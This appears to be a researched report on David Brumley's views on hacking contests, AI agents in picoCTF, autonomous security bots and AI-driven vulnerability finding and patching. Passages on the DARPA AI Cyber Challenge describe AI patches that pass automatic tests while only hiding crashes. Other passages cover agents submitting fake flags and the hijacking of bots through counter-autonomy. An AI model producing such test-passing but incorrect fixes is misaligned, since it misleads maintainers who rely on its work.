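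Tim Becker, then a PPP captain, gave an argument that may be stronger. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that there were plenty of legal ways to get paid for these skills, and he had earned money himself by reporting flaws in Android and Chrome. A teenager who already likes breaking into things may be safer with a legal outlet. Neither man supported his argument with figures on what former students do with their skills.

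### From a school contest to DEF CON

Carnegie Mellon likes to use Becker's career as an example. He was a high school student planning to study physics when a teacher told him about the first picoCTF. He entered with two friends, came third, and chose Carnegie Mellon as a result. The university openly recruited from the contest's top ten finishers.

PPP began in 2009, and The Cipher Brief describes Brumley as a founding member. AI Engineer's 2026 biography, *David Brumley*, says he still advises Carnegie Mellon's hacking teams. He told Burns that the university uses international contests to measure its best students. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON* reports a ninth DEF CON title in 13 years in August 2025, which PPP won together with a University of British Columbia team and hackers from Theori, a company that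 Carnegie Mellon alumni started. In 2017 the team was funding itself with $50,000 to $100,000 a year in prize money. Its members, some of them former picoCTF players, also write puzzles for picoCTF, including many of the hardest.

### How many students, and what did they learn?

Participation figures are hard to compare because some count teams, some count students, and some include teachers or adults. *Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF hacking competition* (Tkacik, 2017) gives the numbers of both students and teams for 2017.

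| Contest | Number | Who it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,938 | Teams that solved at least one puzzle | Chapman and Brumley |
| 2013 | 8,000–10,000 | Students (estimate) | Chapman and Brumley |
| 2013 | About 6,600 | Students and teachers | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2017 | 18,000 | US middle and high school students, in over 12,000 teams | Tkacik |
| 2018 | 27,221 | All participants, of whom 13,596 were eligible for school prizes | Owens and colleagues |
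| 2019 | 39,349 | All participants | Kearns and colleagues |
| 2025 | Over 18,000 | All participants | CyLab |
| 2026 | 14,286 | All participants, of whom 4,338 were in middle or high school | Kearns and colleagues |

The 2025 figure may be out of date. SoS-VO's *picoCTF Aims to Close the Cybersecurity Talent Gap*, which summarizes an earlier version of the same article, gives a figure of over 18,000 for 2022. If the other totals are comparable, the contest has shrunk since 2019 while the year-round site has grown. The site had over 600,000 users in 2024 and more than a million registered users by April 2026.

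This is a wide reach for a free program. Chapman, Burket and Brumley (2014) found in *PicoCTF* that students in the first contest played for an average of 12 hours. But most were not complete beginners. In the 2013 survey, 61% of students already had experience with object-oriented programming, and 30% said they had hacked before.

There is less evidence on skills. Owens and colleagues found that players got further through the 2018 contest than the 2017 one after the organizers added more easy and intermediate puzzles. Students whose teachers used picoCTF's classroom feature also solved more, although their teachers may simply have been keener. Neither result shows whether students could do security work afterwards. The evidence on careers is mostly stories like Becker's. Carnegie Mellon says some past contributors joined Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. CyLab cites more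 than 700,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States but doesn't say how many former players took cybersecurity jobs.

### AI agents enter the contest

In spring 2025, Keane Lucas of Anthropic entered Claude on a whim in picoCTF, the hacking contest Brumley's project runs for school students, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Claude solved 32 of the 41 puzzles and placed 297th of 10,460 teams, Anthropic later reported. A few weeks later, it solved none of the puzzles in PlaidCTF, the much harder contest that Brumley's team, PPP, runs for experienced hackers.

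Another agent, CTFAgent, attempted 89 picoCTF puzzles. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that the agent placed above the 88th percentile of more than 10,000 human teams when it worked alone, and that a person's help raised it only to the 94th.

CyLab's July 2025 article did not mention AI. By April 2026, Kearns and colleagues were treating it as the main change in the contest's history. In the 2026 contest, the median hard puzzle was first solved within 5 minutes of the opening, compared with about 40 minutes in the two previous years. The share of the field solving a typical hard puzzle rose from 5–7% to above 18%. All of the top 50 teams solved everything, so only speed separated them. Two years earlier, Brumley had told the winners, "You are now the experts," but a perfect score in 2026 was much weaker evidence of expertise.

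Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools players used, so they considered explanations other than AI. Leaked answers usually spread later and among weaker teams, whereas this jump was immediate and occurred among the top teams. They also say the puzzles were no easier, though this rests partly on their own judgment. Even so, AI is the most likely cause of the sudden jump, especially since the logs showed some players running agents.

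They are less convincing when they suggest that AI may be holding back learning. Among players who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But a percentile is relative to other players, so if the whole field gets help from AI, a player can learn a great deal and still not move up. The two groups also differed in size and probably in experience.

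Some students' agents found websites with fake flags and submitted the flags without the students checking them. The students then appealed against disqualification and asked CyLab to get the sites taken down. Brumley's "human-on-the-loop" should catch this kind of mistake, but these students had not learned to supervise their tools.

In 2013, picoCTF let teams use any resource except direct help from outsiders. Kearns and colleagues mention disqualifications in 2026 after conduct such as automated scanning and floods of wrong answers, but they cite no ban on AI itself and doubt that anyone could enforce one across a large, anonymous contest. Other organizers have tried to restrict AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even an open ChatGPT window, arguing that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers solve a puzzle with one prompt. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division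 in 2026. Motivation matters for Brumley's case because practice works only if students choose to do it.

### What should students learn now?

CyLab is responding with lessons on how AI systems fail and how to test and limit agents. It is also developing puzzles that require students to explain their solutions, and it wants more contests in classrooms, where students can see how their classmates work.

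Brumley does not appear to have said what school students should learn now. He comes closest in an essay for researchers, Bugcrowd's *What happens to research when AI starts solving problems*, where he writes that "bug finding is now just plumbing". He wants researchers to choose the right questions, decide what evidence should count as proof of a flaw, and study which flaws AI keeps missing. He calls the change "bittersweet" because he and many colleagues spent years learning to do by hand what agents now do. He does not explain how beginners would develop the judgment this work requires without similar practice.

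## Does he think autonomous systems favor attackers or defenders?

In the years after the Cyber Grand Challenge, Brumley expected autonomous systems to help defenders, because machines could check the world's software before criminals got to it. By 2026 he was warning that AI is better at exploiting flaws than repairing them, which favors attackers for now.

### Checking every program first

An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Brumley's solution is to have machines check everything. He told The Cipher Brief that a newly bought wireless router is probably vulnerable and escapes attack only because there is so much other software that "no one's gotten around to it". He expected bots to find such flaws first. The interview probably dates from early February 2017, when the news service Cyware listed The Cipher Brief's *Autonomous Hacking Bots are a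 Menace or Savior?* (2017) under the tag "CyLab".

Brumley had studied routers himself. *Towards Automated Dynamic Analysis for Linux-based Embedded Firmware* (Chen, Egele and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes Firmadyne, a system that tests firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. Firmadyne downloaded 23,035 firmware images (complete copies of a device's software) from 42 manufacturers, unpacked each one and started it in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware. It watched each image run for 60 seconds to learn which network addresses the firmware used, then tried 74 exploits and checked which ones worked.

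The team could unpack 9,486 of the images and reach only 1,971 over the emulated network. Of the reachable images, 846 (43%) were vulnerable to at least one exploit. Another 41 images failed the reachability check but were also vulnerable, for a total of 887 vulnerable images from at least 89 products.

Sixty of the exploits were already known, and most of those came from Metasploit, a popular collection of attack tools. The other 14 used previously unreported flaws. The researchers wrote these 14 by hand, with some help from Firmadyne, which, for instance, listed web pages that opened without a password. A 2017 MIT Technology Review story, which Techwarm summarized, instead credits the software with finding them.

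The new flaws affected only 69 images. The other 818 vulnerable images had only flaws that already had exploits, so their owners needed patches more than new discoveries. Chen and colleagues could not tell which images were current, so some of these were probably old versions that the manufacturer had since fixed.

A later study suggests that old versions are only part of the explanation. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* describes tests by Hui Jun Tay and collaborators on 3,569 versions of router and camera software. They found 422 previously unknown combinations of a device and a public attack that works on it. They estimate that more than a million devices online may be vulnerable even with the manufacturer's latest software, often because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Publishing a flaw can make this worse, because the manufacturer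 lists only the models it knows are affected and an attacker can look for the flaw in others.

Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if patches follow quickly, since attackers can run the same tools. Brumley wanted to automate patching too. In the 2017 story he imagined a world where a hacker could use a new exploit on just one machine before a patch stopped it. Giovanni Vigna, who had led the third-placed team in the Cyber Grand Challenge, replied that no router company would send out an untested patch that "could take all their devices offline". Brumley said he was not against human checks but felt they slowed the process. Vigna's objection is especially strong for routers, because a bad update can cut off the connection the owner needs to download a fix.

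### Using an attacker's own exploit

Brumley also supported active defense, which he defined for The Cipher Brief as using offense "just enough to deny an enemy an action". His example was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can flood a website with traffic. The defender takes down the botnet instead of strengthening the website's own defenses.

He wanted bots to reuse attackers' exploits too. An attacker who uses an exploit gives the target a copy of it, and Brumley thought the defender should keep that copy and use it "at a time and place of your choosing". He considered it a human error not to do this, and thought bots would make that error less common. Reusing exploits is good strategy in a hacking contest, where every other team is a legitimate target.

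Outside a contest, the defender first has to identify the attacker. Brumley said this is difficult, and that hacking bots perhaps shouldn't be completely autonomous for that reason. A bot reacts so fast that misidentifying the attacker can do harm almost at once. He compared the situation to a customer walking into a bank in a cap and dark glasses. The staff may be on alert, but they don't treat him as a robber. Botnets make the problem harder because the computers sending the traffic belong to other victims. Brumley wanted defenders to be "100 percent certain" before they acted. If identification is as hard as he says, that standard would rule out most automatic counterattacks.

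Governments face a related choice when they find a zero-day. In Brumley's example, US intelligence finds a flaw in Windows 10. If it tells Microsoft, the patch protects everyone, including a wanted criminal who uses Windows. If it keeps the flaw secret, it may be able to break into the criminal's computer, but an enemy can use the same flaw against Americans. Brumley did not recommend either course, and he did not say how automation would change the choice, though The Cipher Brief had asked. His forecast that bots will check all software suggests that automation strengthens the case for disclosure, because a rival's bot will probably find the same flaw soon.

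The interviewer also asked whether criminals could hijack the bots. Brumley called this a form of counter-autonomy, which means attacking an autonomous system through its automation, and said designers had to build in safeguards. Mayhem's team had used a mild form of it in 2016, when it tried to provoke rivals into needless repairs. A bot that strikes back would be a more dangerous target, since anyone who could fake the source of an attack might turn the bot against an innocent company.

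### False alarms and adaptable attackers

Brumley is more skeptical about using machine learning to detect network intruders. In ForAllSecure's *Why I'm Not Sold On Machine Learning In Autonomous Security*, he considers a product advertised as detecting attacks with 99% accuracy. Most attacks fail, he writes, so the customer should care about intrusions, the few attacks that succeed.

Because intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in a million is an intrusion and the detector is right 99% of the time. Out of a million events, it will probably flag the one intrusion, but it will also flag 1% of the harmless events, or about 10,000. Brumley cites a rule of thumb that an analyst can handle about ten events an hour. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, to check them all. For even half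 of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in a million.

His other objection is that attackers adapt. Malware authors use VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products, to test their programs, and alter them until they escape detection. Brumley also cites University of Virginia researchers who, in 2016, automatically produced an undetected version of every malicious PDF in their study. He is less convincing when he invokes the "No Free Lunch" theorem, because the fact that no single model works best for every problem does not show that a particular detector is easy to fool.

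He has more confidence in automated software testing. In Infosecurity Magazine, he argues that techniques such as fuzzing have "zero false positives", and that attackers can't evade the test because they don't control which programs a company runs. The point about evasion is good, but the claim about false positives is true only of crashes. A crash is always real, but most of the first bugs his team reported to Debian were not security problems. Treating every crash as a vulnerability would repeat the mistake he criticizes in network products, which treat every attack as an intrusion. ForAllSecure also sold the kind of tool he preferred, and its copy of the article ends with an offer of a free Mayhem trial.

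Brumley took a similar position at a 2019 workshop. In the National Academies' *Wrap-Up Discussion*, another speaker recalls his view that autonomy would matter more to cybersecurity than machine learning. Brumley himself said that AI for finding and weaponizing flaws was still being developed in the United States, and probably in China and Israel. Others at the workshop expected attackers to benefit first. A data scientist from US Cyber Command said defenders did not trust the technology enough to adopt it, and John Manferdelli of Northeastern University thought attackers were more eager to use it because they could profit from it quickly.

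### Patches that treat the symptom

By 2026 Brumley's main concern was fixing software flaws. Bugcrowd, summarizing a webinar with him and its chief executive, Dave Gerry, writes that AI patching is not keeping pace with AI exploitation. Brumley cited as evidence the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. He said AI tends to fix the one spot where a program fails, while a human engineer would make a more systemic repair.

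For example, if ten parts of a program use the same faulty function, adding a check before one of them stops the crash a tester reported but leaves nine other ways to reach the flaw. Correcting the function closes all ten. Mayhem's targeted patches in 2016 were also spot fixes.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the final of the newer contest, in which seven systems spent about 143 hours examining real open-source software with 63 known flaws, most of them planted. The two highest-scoring systems got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The researchers also tested two simpler AI agents in the laboratory. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be incorrect. Some of the incorrect patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended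 by itself. Others closed one path to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did.

These results support Brumley's description of AI patches, with some exceptions. In one program, some systems recognized that five flaws were the same mistake in different places and repaired them together. The contest is weaker evidence that patching lags exploitation, because DARPA asked for inputs that triggered a flaw, such as by causing a crash, rather than full exploits. Zhang and colleagues also did not have human engineers patch the same flaws for comparison. The systems discovered 25 zero-days and patched only 12, which does show a gap between finding and fixing. But the final was in August 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

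Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in both skills. It sells AI developers training environments in which a model practices on real vulnerable software and receives automatic feedback. Separate tasks teach the model to find flaws, to prove that an attacker could trigger them, and to take control of the program. Others teach it to write patches that don't break the software and to check new code for flaws. Brumley's company could therefore help close or widen the gap he describes, depending on what its customers choose to train.

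### Reports that nobody checked

AI has also made it easy to submit incorrect bug reports. Brumley said in the webinar that many people use AI to find vulnerabilities "but they don't validate them", and that the results are "slop". In March 2026 Bugcrowd tightened its rules after the queue of reports awaiting review grew by 334% in three weeks. Almost all of the increase came from reports with thin evidence and no real testing.

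Writing a convincing vulnerability report used to require understanding the code, reproducing the flaw and building a proof of concept. A language model can now produce similar text with almost no human effort, but someone still has to check whether the flaw exists. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 20 reports in early 2026, none of which described a real vulnerability.

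Bugcrowd now suspends people for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row, makes them verify their identity, and limits how many reports newcomers can submit. It does not want to ban AI, because good researchers use it too. Most importantly, in its view, nobody should have to spend time on a report unless it includes a working proof of concept or a computer can confirm the flaw. That rule is harder to apply to flaws that show no sign of an error, like the shareable gift link in Brumley's example.

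Restrictions on newcomers may also keep out some good reports. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he found a real flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours with two free AI models.

### Who is ahead in 2026?

Gerry, not Brumley, said in the webinar that AI lets "very unsophisticated attackers" carry out sophisticated attacks. Bugcrowd adds that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 53 days in 2024 to 8 hours in 2026, and that 82% of hackers regularly use AI. It does not attribute either figure to Gerry or Brumley, or explain how they were measured. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports a similar concern from three security leaders, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, who told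 Otto that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

The National Academies reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that their experts expect AI to favor attackers at first, because attacks will take less time, skill and effort. With enough investment, the advantage may later move to defenders who search, patch and monitor continuously. Vigna, who had doubted Brumley's vision in 2017, was one of the experts. Another, Nadya Bliss, stressed incentives more than Brumley does, arguing that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless companies have a reason to care about it. Incentives may explain the router problem better than a lack of tools does, since a manufacturer earns little by updating a device it sold ten years ago.

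Events in October 2026 seemed to support the warnings. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, describe governments and companies rushing to fix severe flaws that AI had revealed. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, writes that the month's incidents show how AI has given attackers an edge. But incidents are a biased measure of which side has the advantage, because flaws that defenders quietly fix in time rarely make the news.

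*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public vulnerability records to include those quieter cases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk compared them with Chinese and Russian companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies.

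The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the number of disclosed flaws rose while the number exploited stayed about the same. The fall therefore does not mean that there were fewer successful attacks. The result still supports Brumley's original argument, because the companies revealed many more flaws without giving attackers more that they could use.

The conditions were unusually favorable to the defenders, which were some of the world's richest technology companies and had a much stronger model than the public could get. A small router manufacturer might not have enough engineers to fix twice as many flaws. Mosk could see when a company released a patch, but not whether its customers installed it.
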